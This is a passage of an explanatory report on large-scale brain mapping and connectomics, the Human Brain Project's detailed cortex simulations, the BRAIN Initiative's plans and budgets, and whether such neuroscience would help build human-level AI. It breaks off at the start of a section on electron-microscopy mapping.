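# Large-scale brain mapping and whether neuroscience would help build human-level artificial intelligence

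## Brains, brain maps and the question in dispute

Large-scale brain mapping is the attempt to record the nerve cells, or neurons, in a whole brain or a large part of one, the connections between them and, in some projects, what the cells do while the animal is alive. A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the synapses that link them. Connectomics is the making and study of such maps. Since 2013 governments have spent billions on mapping and modelling brains, chiefly through Europe's Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative in the United States.

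*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons for doing this work: basic insight into perception and memory, faster testing of treatments, and AI systems whose design mirrors that of the human brain. Some backers of the big projects went further and expected the results to show engineers how to build human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly the range of mental work a person can. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on how much of what an AI engineer needs can be found in a brain map.

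### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026), an essay by the head of Google's connectomics team and a Harvard neurobiologist, describes how neurons receive and send signals. Branching fibres called dendrites collect signals from the senses or from other neurons. Another fibre, called the axon, carries the cell's own signal onward and branches as it goes. Many neurons receive signals from thousands of partners and send signals to thousands.

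The signal is usually a spike, a voltage pulse lasting about a millisecond. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and incoming signals raise or lower it. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike, which runs down the axon. Spikes from one cell are all much the same size, so their timing and frequency are what matter. In human recordings, neurons in the cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain) typically average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second, and some reach 10 to 20 during a task. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, however, most neurons probably pass on smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes.

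A synapse is the junction where an axon meets the next cell. A spike arriving there releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Some pairs of neurons also have direct electrical links called gap junctions. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit behaves, often without any structural change that standard microscopy would detect.

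Synapses also change with use, which is called plasticity. A synapse may strengthen or weaken depending on the recent spikes of the two cells it joins, and over longer periods neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. Most neuroscientists think plasticity is the main physical basis of learning. Even the worm learns, becoming more attracted to smells it has encountered with food.

### From 302 neurons to 86 billion

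Four animals come up repeatedly in this field. The worm's neuron count below comes from *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* and is for the hermaphrodite; males have 385 neurons. The worm's synapse count and the fly's figures come from *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), which presented the female fly's connectome. The mouse and human numbers come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

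| Animal | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*), whole body | 302 | about 10,000 |
| Fruit fly, adult female brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million between mapped neurons |
| Mouse brain | 63–70 million | no full count |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion |

The number of neurons increases by a factor of a little under 500 from worm to fly and again from fly to mouse, then by about 1,300 from mouse to human. The number of synapses increases even faster, since the fly has around 390 per neuron and the human cortex has something like 10,000.

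The human figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its fame suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of just four men. Those four measurements vary so much that they only support an average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. The uncertainty hardly matters here, since even the low end is about 900 times the mouse's total.

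Neuron counts don't measure intelligence either. Elephants have an estimated 257 billion neurons. About 69 billion of the human total are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain and best known for helping to coordinate movement, and only about 16 billion are in the cortex. The counts in the table do indicate the size of the mapping job. Researchers have complete synapse-level maps of the worm and the fly. For the mouse and the human, the largest finished pieces are about a cubic millimetre each, or roughly 0.2 percent of a mouse brain and a millionth of a human one.

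### Wiring, activity and molecules

"Brain data" covers three rather different things, and each has holes that the others might fill.

A connectome is a record of a brain's wiring. Researchers make one from a dead brain by imaging very thin layers and tracing every cell from layer to layer. The largest so far for a whole brain covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A map like this can show that one cell contacts another at, say, twelve synapses, but not how strongly the first cell can affect the second. In *Connectomes*, a review that is mostly enthusiastic about the fly maps, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) warn that synapse counts do not convert directly into functional weights, and that wiring alone cannot specify a neuron's excitability, its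 chemical surroundings or how its synapses change. *Disentangling how the brain is wired* adds that electron microscopy does not characterise electrical synapses (gap junctions) or diffusing chemical signals, although the first worm map did include some 600 gap junctions.

A connectome also records only one animal at one moment. Jain and Lichtman note that brains inherit their structure and then modify it through experience. An adult's wiring diagram therefore includes both inherited and acquired connections, but does not show which are which. This is a drawback for anyone hoping to copy the brain's design to build a machine that learns.

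Researchers record neural activity in living animals. Electrodes can time single spikes to the millisecond, but only in a few thousand cells at most. Calcium imaging uses a molecule that glows brighter when a neuron is active. It can record up to a million cells in the mouse cortex, but at about two frames a second, which is far too slow to separate one spike from the next. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-spike precision. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the closest attempts covered about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, both at slower speeds.

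Recording sessions usually last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head clamped in place. Recordings also don't show how the neurons are connected. If two cells tend to fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To find out which, the experimenter has to switch particular neurons on or off and observe the effect.

The remaining kind of data describes cell types and molecules, such as the genes a neuron uses, the transmitter it releases, and the receptors and ion channels it carries. These properties strongly affect how excitable the cell is and how strong its synapses are, so they are a large part of what a wiring diagram alone leaves out. Biologists use them, along with shape and connections, to group neurons into types; the male fly has 11,710 types. A list of types does not show which neurons connect to each other or when they fire, and the molecular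 data are still limited. Current methods can label around 20 proteins in expanded brain tissue, while the worm's genome alone encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, which are only one class of signalling molecule.

The obvious remedy is to collect all the data from the same animal, but hardly anyone has managed it. The imbalance will probably get worse before it gets better. A laboratory can image preserved dead tissue for as long as it has funding, whereas light scattering limits cellular imaging in a living brain to a depth of about a millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of ever larger brains, while recordings from single cells in those brains remain patchy. For a mouse or a human, large-scale mapping will therefore mostly mean mapping the wiring.

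### Marr's three levels

Suppose all the data existed. It would still be unclear what an engineer ought to take from it. The usual vocabulary for this question comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist whose book *Vision* (1982) separated three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information:

- The computational level is the problem the system solves, and why.
- The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, along with the way it represents its inputs and outputs.
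- The implementation level is the physical mechanism that carries the procedure out.

Addition is a simple example. The problem is to find the sum of two numbers. One algorithm adds them in decimal, carrying digits from right to left; another does the same in binary. The mechanism could be a pencil, a set of gears or a chip. Someone who wants to build a calculator needs to know the problem and a workable algorithm, but not how the gears in an earlier calculator were made.

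*Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena* recounts that Marr was reacting against neuroscientists' preoccupation with the properties of individual cells. Pillow (2024) quotes the best-known line from Marr's book, which compares studying perception through neurons alone to "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". Marr thought the nature of the problem that perception solves explained more about perception than the hardware did.

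In the abstract of an earlier memo, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio distinguished four levels and called them "nearly independent", but they also wrote that the choice of algorithm depends partly on the mechanisms available. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) likewise hold that neural details constrain which algorithms a brain could be running.

If the brain's mechanism narrows down the algorithm, a wiring diagram is evidence about how brains think, and an engineer can use that evidence without copying any cells. If the mechanism only loosely constrains the algorithm, the diagram may mostly record how evolution coped with slow, wet parts that had little energy to run on, and chips have no such parts. Much of the disagreement over neuroscience and AI is about which of Marr's levels AI can use.

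### What an artificial neural network is made of

Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. The basic unit is a very loose sketch of a neuron. It takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights correspond to synaptic strengths, and b is an adjustable offset. The standard version has no spikes, no neuromodulators and essentially no cell types. Four factors determine what a network of these units becomes.

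The architecture is how the parts are arranged and connected before learning starts: how many layers, which feeds which. The training data is the stock of examples. The loss function is the quantity the network is trained to make small. For a language model predicting the next word it is commonly −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave the right word a 10 percent chance has a loss of 2.30 on that word; at 50 percent the loss is 0.69. (Systems that learn by trial and error have a reward function instead, a rule that scores outcomes as good or bad.)

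The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights. In the usual one, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and every weight then moves a little way in the helpful direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the step size, one of the settings engineers call hyperparameters. Training repeats this step a huge number of times.

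The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) records a workshop at which Ankit Patel, who holds posts in neuroscience at Baylor College of Medicine and in engineering at Rice University, gave a similar list of what AI engineers worry about: architecture, functions, hyperparameters, and diverse, high-quality data. The list is useful for asking what a brain map would add. Wiring looks most relevant to architecture. Plasticity is the brain's counterpart to a learning rule, and a single static map captures it poorly. Experience is the counterpart to training data. It is an open question whether the brain has anything that deserves to be called a loss function, and a list of connections would not obviously settle it.

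Marr's levels don't quite fit a trained network. The loss and the data define the problem, and the chip is the mechanism, but nobody writes the algorithm in between. Training produces it, and it is spread over billions of weights. An engineer can therefore get a working algorithm without first understanding one taken from a brain or any other source.

### Three claims and four views

People who say that neuroscience matters for AI may mean any of three things.

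The strongest claim is that nobody will reach human-level AI without studying brains. A single human-level AI built without studying them would refute this. Jain and Lichtman call the brain the only existing proof that general, robust and energy-efficient intelligence is possible. That is a good reason to look at brains, but it doesn't show how many ways there are to build such intelligence.

A weaker claim is that studying brains would speed up the development of human-level AI. A fair way to judge how much it would help is to compare it with what the same money and talent would achieve in chips, data or ordinary machine-learning research.

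The third claim is that large-scale mapping in particular would speed up AI. This could be false even if neuroscience does speed up AI, because the useful ideas might come from psychology or from small experiments on a few hundred cells. Jain and Lichtman make this claim, and they expect connectomes to be a rich source of inspiration for new architectures and algorithms.

One person can answer the three questions differently. At the National Academies workshop, Patel rejected necessity, saying that building powerful AI no longer requires insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. Patel also thought that the brain's ability to learn from few examples could point the way to more efficient algorithms, which allows for some acceleration. Yet Patel urged grant reviewers to be sceptical of any proposal promising that an experiment will advance AI. The claim that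 AI helps neuroscience is much less contentious. Software now does most of the tracing in connectomics, though the male fly map still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

Four views of neuroscience's role in building human-level AI have had serious support. Advocates of detailed simulation, the idea behind the Human Brain Project, hope to copy the brain's mechanism closely enough to reproduce its abilities, whether or not anyone understands the algorithm. Advocates of circuit mapping, an approach taken up by the BRAIN Initiative, want wiring and activity data to work out the brain's algorithms, which engineers could then rewrite for ordinary computers. A third camp would borrow general principles from the brain, such as how it learns or what it rewards, and sees no need to wait for a complete map. Sceptics reply that AI needs little from neuroscience, because engineers can define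 the problem and use computation and data to find the algorithm.

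## The case for simulating the brain in detail, and the Human Brain Project

The best-known advocate of detailed simulation is Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne. In a 2009 TED talk, he announced a mission "to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* lists his three reasons, none of which concerned machine intelligence: people need to understand the brain to get along in society, animal experiments can reveal only so much about humans, and drugs for mental disorders are not good enough. According to Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises*, Markram told the audience "We can do it within 10 years" and offered to send TED a talking hologram if the project succeeded.

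Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) made a more careful argument than the talk in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. They doubted that experimental mapping alone could supply enough data to explain how the cortex works. But existing measurements constrain one another. For example, the shapes and positions of neurons limit where their synapses can be. So a team can gather the known facts, use biological rules to infer the missing ones, and build and run a simulation from them. If the simulated activity resembles a brain's, researchers can do experiments on the model that nobody could do on an animal, and find out what each kind of cell and synapse contributes. Brain-like computing is the last step. The grant proposal for the Human Brain Project gave the project's final aim as "to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

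In Marr's terms, the plan is to copy the brain's implementation and expect that to reproduce its algorithm too. A simulation that reproduced everything relevant in a human brain would do what the brain does, even if its builders did not know beforehand which details were relevant. A simpler model might leave out something essential. Markram and colleagues pointed out that simpler models had not explained why cortical synapses differ so much in strength and behaviour, or why they sit at particular places on a neuron.

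Earlier modellers had hoped for the same thing. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* describes a model of 3,560 neurons by Traub and colleagues that produced sleep rhythms and epileptic bursts. The model lacked many cell types and had no synaptic plasticity, and its makers called it an extremely preliminary step and wanted more detail. They may have been right, but if modellers respond to every shortfall by asking for more detail, it is hard to say what result would count against the approach.

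### How a detailed simulation works

The clearest example is a model published in 2015 by the Blue Brain Project, Markram's programme at EPFL. It covers 0.29 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's cortex, in the area that handles touch from the hind limb, and has about 31,000 neurons.

Each neuron is a branching chain of compartments, short stretches of dendrite or axon that are small enough to have a single voltage. The standard equation for one compartment, which goes back to Hodgkin and Huxley's work on the squid axon, looks like this:

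C · dV/dt = Σ gᵢaᵢ(Eᵢ − V) + Σ sₖ(Eₖ − V) + Σ hⱼ(Vⱼ − V)

V is the compartment's voltage and C is its capacity to store charge. The first sum covers the ion channels, pores that let charged atoms cross the membrane. For each channel type i, gᵢ is the conductance with every channel open, aᵢ is the fraction open at that moment, and Eᵢ is the voltage towards which the channel pulls V. The second sum covers synapses, whose conductance sₖ jumps when a spike arrives, then decays. The third sum is the current flowing in from neighbouring compartments.

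Sodium channels pull a neuron's voltage towards roughly +50 millivolts, and potassium channels pull it towards roughly −90. In a spike, a neuron resting at −70 opens its sodium channels, so its voltage rises sharply, and its potassium channels then bring it back down. The computer solves the equation for every compartment repeatedly, in steps of a small fraction of a millisecond.

The equation is old and well tested. The difficulty is finding the constants, and here the team had to infer a great deal.

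To model the neurons' shapes, the researchers first labelled more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain, but only 2,052 stained well enough to classify and 1,009 became full digital tracings. Software regrew the branches that slicing had cut off and made slightly altered copies of the neurons to fill the volume. An optimisation algorithm adjusted the densities of 13 classes of ion channel until a model cell matched features of real recordings, such as spike height and frequency. The team then tried the fitted densities on other model cells, tested those cells with different stimuli and kept the roughly 40 percent that behaved realistically.

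Nobody had a wiring diagram of this tissue, so the software inferred the connections from the cells' shapes and positions. It found 638 million spots where an axon passed close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse. Real cortex has far fewer synapses, so an algorithm kept only 36.7 million of these, about 6 percent, to match the measured density of synaptic swellings along axons and the usual number of synapses per connected pair of neurons. The resulting connectome is plausible, but it does not reproduce the wiring of any actual rat.

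The weakest part of the model was its synapse strengths. When the team used published values, the simulated responses were too small, so it raised the excitatory strengths about threefold and the inhibitory ones about twofold. Most of the model's 1,941 types of connection had no published value. For those, the team used averages from broader classes and gave each synapse a random value around the average. For ten connection types that the team had not used to set the strengths, the correlation between simulated and real responses was 0.6.

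The simulation still reproduced a fair amount of biology without further tuning. It produced slow bursts about once a second, as slices of real cortex do. When the team sent a pulse through 60 incoming fibres to imitate the flick of a whisker, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells tended to lead, as in live rats, although fewer cells reduced their firing than in the animals. Because nobody had put these patterns in by hand, they are good evidence that a model built from sparse data can reproduce the general statistics of cortical activity. The team also tested whether single neurons could distinguish two such inputs arriving at different places. Many of the large cells in layer 5 could do so when the inputs were 150 micrometres apart, and a few could at 50. Telling two touches apart is a basic part of perception, but the study did not have the circuit use this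 ability for a task.

### From launch to mediation

The European Commission launched the Human Brain Project in October 2013 as one of its first two "flagships", which are large, long-term research programmes. It drew on Blue Brain and several earlier European efforts in simulation and brain-like chips. News reports put the award at a billion euros, but the EU contributed €607 million over the decade, according to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert review for the Commission. More than 500 researchers at 155 institutions took part.

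In July 2014, within months of the project's start, several hundred scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission for a review of the project's governance and scientific approach, and for an independent steering committee. The project's board set up a mediation that September, and a committee of 27 reported in March 2015. It advised the project to set concrete objectives it could achieve in the time available, do fewer things, bring in cognitive and systems neuroscience, open part of the budget to outsiders, and describe its mission accurately. Markram lost the leadership that year.

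Observers disagree somewhat about the main cause of the project's problems. Mineault (2026), a neuroscientist, largely blames leadership in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, arguing that a consortium of more than a hundred institutions needed one leader with a clear and achievable vision, and that Markram overpromised. The sociologist Tara Mahfoud followed the project from 2014 to 2023 and spent six months in Markram's laboratory. In *A postmortem of the Human Brain Project*, Mahfoud (2026) stresses the tension between a field with many approaches and a project that set out to unify it. Both explanations can be true, but a better manager would still have faced that tension.

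After the mediation, the project moved away from a single bottom-up simulation. It added work that began from behaviour and cognition, and put more of its effort into shared data, software and computing. It ended in 2023.

### What the money bought

The project's most widely praised product is the Multilevel Human Brain Atlas, which contains more than 200 maps of brain areas. Researchers made the maps by staining and imaging slices 20 micrometres thick from several people's brains. The maps are probabilistic because the borders between areas vary from person to person. EBRAINS, an online infrastructure, hosts the atlas along with about a thousand datasets and 160 tools. Pipa and colleagues count more than 10,000 users. The Commission gave EBRAINS a further €38 million in January 2024, in a grant that CORDIS's *Anticipating the future of digital neuroscience* lists as ending in December 2026.

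The project's work closest to use in patients is a much coarser simulation called The Virtual Brain. It represents each brain region by a few equations for the average activity of its neurons, and connects the regions using a patient's own scans. Surgeons hope it will help them find where seizures begin, and in 2024 a French trial was testing this at 13 hospitals, with an expected 356 patients. So the project's best prospect in medicine came from leaving out the cellular detail. Pipa and colleagues note that these models cannot yet represent cognition.

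The project's most direct contribution to computing was neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips whose circuits imitate the spiking, event-driven signalling of neurons. Supercomputers typically need several minutes, and kilowatts or even megawatts of power, to simulate one second of activity in a large network of cells. The project backed two alternatives:

- SpiNNaker, which began in the UK, links a very large number of ordinary digital processors so that they can exchange spikes efficiently. It runs in real time, in steps of one millisecond.
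- BrainScaleS uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons physically, so that nothing has to solve an equation. It runs about 10,000 times faster than biology, which would squeeze a day of activity into roughly nine seconds.

Both machines existed before 2013. The project paid for the software that opened them to outside researchers as services, and supported a second generation of each. SpiNNaker got important results first in a friendly contest to run a model of a patch of cortex in real time, but teams using supercomputers and GPUs (the chips that most AI runs on) later matched it with newer equipment.

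The benefits for AI were smaller. Pipa and colleagues mention applications in computer vision and robotics, and a learning rule called eProp that runs on the hardware. Since eProp is a way of doing gradient descent with spiking neurons, the basic idea came from machine learning and was then applied to brain-like chips. The panel calls the machines energy-efficient, but its chapter on them gives no measurement comparing their energy use on an AI task with a GPU's, so it is hard to say how much the hardware achieved for AI. Both machines remain available through EBRAINS. A Dresden company, SpiNNcloud Systems, is selling the second SpiNNaker and has pilot projects with BMW and Infineon.

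### A favourable review and its critics

Pipa and colleagues judged the project a success overall. They credited it with a new paradigm of "digital neuroscience", important progress in understanding the brain and a community that now works across disciplines. A somewhat favourable tone was to be expected, because the Commission ordered this review of its own flagship and the director general of the responsible department wrote the foreword. However, the panel was independent, and its detailed chapters are noticeably less positive than its summary.

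The Commission's web page for the review, *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024), advertises "remarkable advances in neuromorphic computing, neuro inspired robotics and AI". But in its chapter on AI, the panel found the work "quite fragmented", with little direct impact on the applications the proposal had foreseen. Few of the results had been added to EBRAINS or tested realistically. The panel found no major breakthroughs on cognition in the early years. It also noted that the original proposal did not mention AI, although it promised machines that could learn like the brain.

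Outside critics had doubted the simulation plan from the start. Mineault looks back at *The Future of the Brain*, a 2014 essay collection. In its afterword, Christof Koch and Gary Marcus predicted that inaccurate and underpowered simulations would cause a public backlash in the 2020s. Koch was then chief scientist of the Allen Institute, which was running its own big-science programme. The backlash came about six years earlier than predicted. In another chapter, Matteo Carandini wrote that putting every subcellular detail into a vast simulation was "not likely to shed light on the underlying computations", particularly since most of those details were unknown.

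Mineault's strongest evidence is a review of Blue Brain's later work. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* presents a model with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, about 140 times the size of the 2015 model. In an assessment published with the paper in the journal *eLife*, reviewers found the results solid but noted that the team "could have likely" obtained them "using a much smaller portion of the model".

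In the published reviews, one reviewer objected that only one figure dealt with the whole region, that no simulation involved an animal performing a task or feeling a realistic touch, and that at some settings the network fell into synchronised bursts resembling epilepsy. The modellers replied that they had to get small pieces right before the whole could run stably, and that their main aim was to publish an open model for others to use. Several follow-up studies have already used the model, for instance to examine what makes up EEG signals. After revisions, the reviewer called the paper a step forward but said that most of the limitations remained.

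That seems a fair verdict on the science, but it gives little support to the original promise. If a model 140 times larger yields results that a small part of it could have produced, then a lack of size and detail was not limiting the work.

### Why detail did not yield intelligence

The first obstacle was missing measurements. Learning changes the strengths of particular synapses, but the 2015 model drew those strengths at random around class averages. If someone replaced every weight in a trained language model with a random number from the right range for its layer, the model would output gibberish, even though its architecture was unchanged and its overall statistics looked normal. A cortex rebuilt from averages has the same problem, however realistic its ion channels are.

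The tissue was also cut off from the rest of the brain. Markram and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of its synapses belong to fibres from outside it. The larger model replaces this missing input with adjustable noise. It also uses data from mice to describe rats, from adults to describe juveniles, and from two parts of the touch cortex to describe the rest.

Inference did not always recover the wiring either. Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, found that the shapes and positions of neurons correctly predict the targets of one major class of inhibitory cell but not those of two others. To correct this, the modellers rewired a version of their circuit using electron microscopy of real mouse cortex. Inference was supposed to reduce the need for measurements like these. (Simulations of the fly brain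 can start from a measured connectome, which makes them a different case.)

The team also did not train the 2015 model on a task, although its synapses weaken and recover over fractions of a second. Real brains learn for years, through a body, in a world where some actions bring rewards and others bring harm. At three minutes of computing per simulated second, simulating one day of a rat's life would take six months. BrainScaleS gets around the speed problem, but a fast circuit still needs a learning rule and a task to learn.

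The Human Brain Project knew this and built a platform for connecting model brains to robot bodies. Pipa and colleagues report that the platform was only partly integrated with the brain models and yielded only a few finished examples. For dexterous tasks such as turning an object in a robot hand, the project's software used an artificial neural network whose layout came from the brain, but trained it with an ordinary machine-learning method, reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

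The simulations also had no agreed test of success. The modellers checked their circuits against firing rates, response times and correlations, but a circuit can match all of those without computing anything of interest. The Human Brain Project had 15 formal performance indicators and exceeded nine, chiefly those that counted the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. Those are sensible targets for an infrastructure, but they didn't measure whether the simulations were getting closer to thought. Machine-learning researchers could measure progress by a model's loss and benchmark scores, and drop ideas that didn't help.

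Defenders can reasonably answer that Markram's stated aims were scientific and medical, and that nobody has simulated a whole mammalian brain from measured values. A faithful whole brain emulation would be intelligent almost by definition, but the Human Brain Project did not come close to building one. Its record is therefore strong evidence against trying to infer a working brain from averages of sparse measurements, but only weak evidence about what a complete set would allow.

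### Fitting a model to recordings instead

Most of the newest large projects train an artificial network to predict recorded brain activity, without specifying the cells. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others have released or begun building such models this year, and that several well-funded teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in them. The teams are betting that more brain data will keep improving these models, much as more text improved language models.

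Stanford's Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026, is among the most ambitious. According to The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging over five years from roughly 100 people, about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

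Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the first of ten planned campaigns, in which volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. They will do this once in a powerful MRI scanner, which locates activity to about a millimetre by tracking blood oxygen, and once wearing magnetic sensors that time activity to the millisecond. The team then plans to train a network on the combined data and test it on conditions left out of its training, on other groups' datasets and against simpler models.

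This avoids many of the earlier problems. The network has a quantity to minimise, its parameters come from training, and it can clearly fail. A comparison with simpler models is what the *eLife* reviewers found lacking in the larger cortex simulation.

The Stanford team gives up observing the mechanism directly. A cubic millimetre of the rat cortex that Markram's group modelled holds more than 100,000 neurons, and a scan at that resolution blurs them together. The team hopes that matching behaviour and fine detail in both space and time will force the model to reproduce activity at a still finer scale, rivalling what electrodes inside the brain would record. This is similar to Markram's original idea that enough partial measurements will determine the ones nobody has made. The Stanford team's idea is easier to check, because electrodes can record the activity in at least some patients.

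Neuroscientists are also divided over what a successful model of this kind would explain. The Transmitter describes a published debate in which Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton discuss whether predicting brain activity helps anyone understand it, and whether understanding also requires a model of the body. AI engineers would face a more practical difficulty, because a network trained to forecast brain scans may use something like the brain's algorithm or may make the same predictions in a different way. They would have to examine the network's inner workings to find out which.

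## The case for mapping circuits to find the brain's algorithms, and the BRAIN Initiative

Markram's group tried to infer the measurements it lacked. Advocates of circuit mapping would rather make those measurements, then deduce from them what procedure the circuit follows. In Marr's terms, they study the implementation to learn the algorithm.

The main public funder of this approach is the BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama launched on 2 April 2013, six months before the Human Brain Project began. Most of its early money was for tools, as its full name, Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies, suggests.

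### A plan for tools and cures

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked a group of neuroscientists to write the plan. Their report, *BRAIN 2025* (2014), proposed ten years of work from fiscal year 2016, with five years mainly for building tools and five mainly for making discoveries with them. It had seven goals: catalogue the types of brain cell, map their connections, record their activity, switch cells on and off to see what they cause, develop theory, study the human brain directly, and combine all of this into an account of how brains produce thought and behaviour.

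The group chose circuits because existing methods did not cover them well. Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues (2015) explain in *The BRAIN Initiative* that researchers could already study single neurons and synapses very closely, or whole brains very coarsely. Scans of human wiring resolved about two millimetres at best. A working circuit, made up of thousands or millions of neurons, falls between these two scales.

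*BRAIN 2025* set a demanding standard for understanding a circuit. Researchers would need to identify its cells, define their connections, observe their activity while the animal behaves, and disturb that activity to test what it does. They would also need to know the algorithms that govern how the circuit processes information, which is the part an AI engineer would want.

None of the seven goals concerns building machines, though, and the long-term benefit the group had in mind was medical. Its main example was Parkinson's disease. The standard drug, L-dopa, becomes less effective over time, and knowledge of the brain's movement circuits helped doctors develop deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes can restore movement for up to several years. It would be unfair to call the BRAIN Initiative a failure for not producing human-level AI. The relevant question here is whether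 it produces something valuable for AI as a by-product.

The programme also had a different structure from the Human Brain Project. Jorgenson and colleagues expected discoveries to be made by small groups in hundreds of laboratories, "not by a central planning committee". As a result, the initiative avoided making a single grand promise with a deadline, but no one group was responsible for turning all the data into algorithms.

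### Rising and falling budgets

The initiative started small. The Society for Neuroscience's *NIH Seeks $4.5 Billion Over 10 Years for BRAIN Initiative* (2014) puts first-year funding at $100 million across all agencies, including $40 million for NIH. The working group recommended that NIH's annual spending rise to $400 million by 2020 and then be $500 million a year until 2025.

Congress has paid for NIH's share through ordinary yearly funding, known as the base, and a supplement from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which set in advance a different amount for each year. The figures below for 2022 to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and those for 2026 come from SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). All years are US fiscal years, which end in September.

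| Fiscal year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

Funding crashed after 2023 because of a decision Congress made that year. The Cures Act payment rose by $298 million, and Congress used the increase to offset a $238 million cut to base funding. When the payment fell again on schedule, Congress did not restore the base. Funding still averaged about $506 million a year from 2022 to 2025, almost exactly what the working group had asked for, but laboratories that hired people in 2023 had to pay them from the lower funding of later years.

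The recovery in 2026 is weaker than the one-third rise in funding suggests. Of the extra $108 million, $104 million was the Cures Act payment already scheduled for that year. NIH has also been paying for more grants several years upfront, which helped cut the number of new neuroscience grants by 37 percent in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in 'bad' NIH funding bill*. Most continuing BRAIN grants get only 90 percent of their planned money this year under NIH's *Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Funding Policies and Considerations*.

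The Cures Act payments have ended. If Congress keeps the base funding unchanged, the 2027 budget will be about $234 million, roughly a third of the 2023 peak. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations have asked for $468 million. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes negotiations still under way, with a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

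The initiative still funds circuit research. On 31 August it announced a programme offering around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators who agree to coordinate closely and share data. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) notes that teams had 38 days to apply.

### Where mapping and AI fit in

Large-scale mapping is a small part of the initiative. Its main mapping programme is BRAIN Initiative Connectivity Across Scales, or BRAIN CONNECTS. NIH expected the first round of 11 grants to total $150 million over five years, or $30 million a year, which is about 7 percent of the initiative's 2026 budget.

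Five of the grants are for electron microscopy methods that could eventually map a whole mouse brain. Three are for methods that tag neurons with genetic sequences, so that DNA sequencing can help show where each cell's fibres go. The other three are for imaging the brains of humans and other primates in less detail, with strong MRI magnets and new X-ray sources. The stated purpose is again to understand circuits and treat disease. For instance, better maps of the bundles of fibres between brain regions could help surgeons place electrodes.

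AI has recently become more prominent in NIH's BRAIN Initiative. In February 2026, *BRAIN Initiative* (2026) invited proposals in NeuroAI, which uses findings about brains to design AI and uses AI to model brains. It asks for models of the brain that people can interpret, energy-efficient neuromorphic hardware, and studies of how intelligence depends on having a body. Applicants must show that their work will use biology to inform the design of computers as well as computers to help biologists.

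This is a modest change from 2014. NIH issued the invitation as a "highlighted topic", which means it describes the research it would like to see and researchers apply through general grant programmes. Only one of the participating institutes says it may set money aside, and only if funds are available. The stated goal is still to improve human health.

### Slice, image, segment, proofread

The standard way to make a connectome is with an electron microscope, because the thinnest axons are too fine to trace with an ordinary light microscope. The process has four steps.

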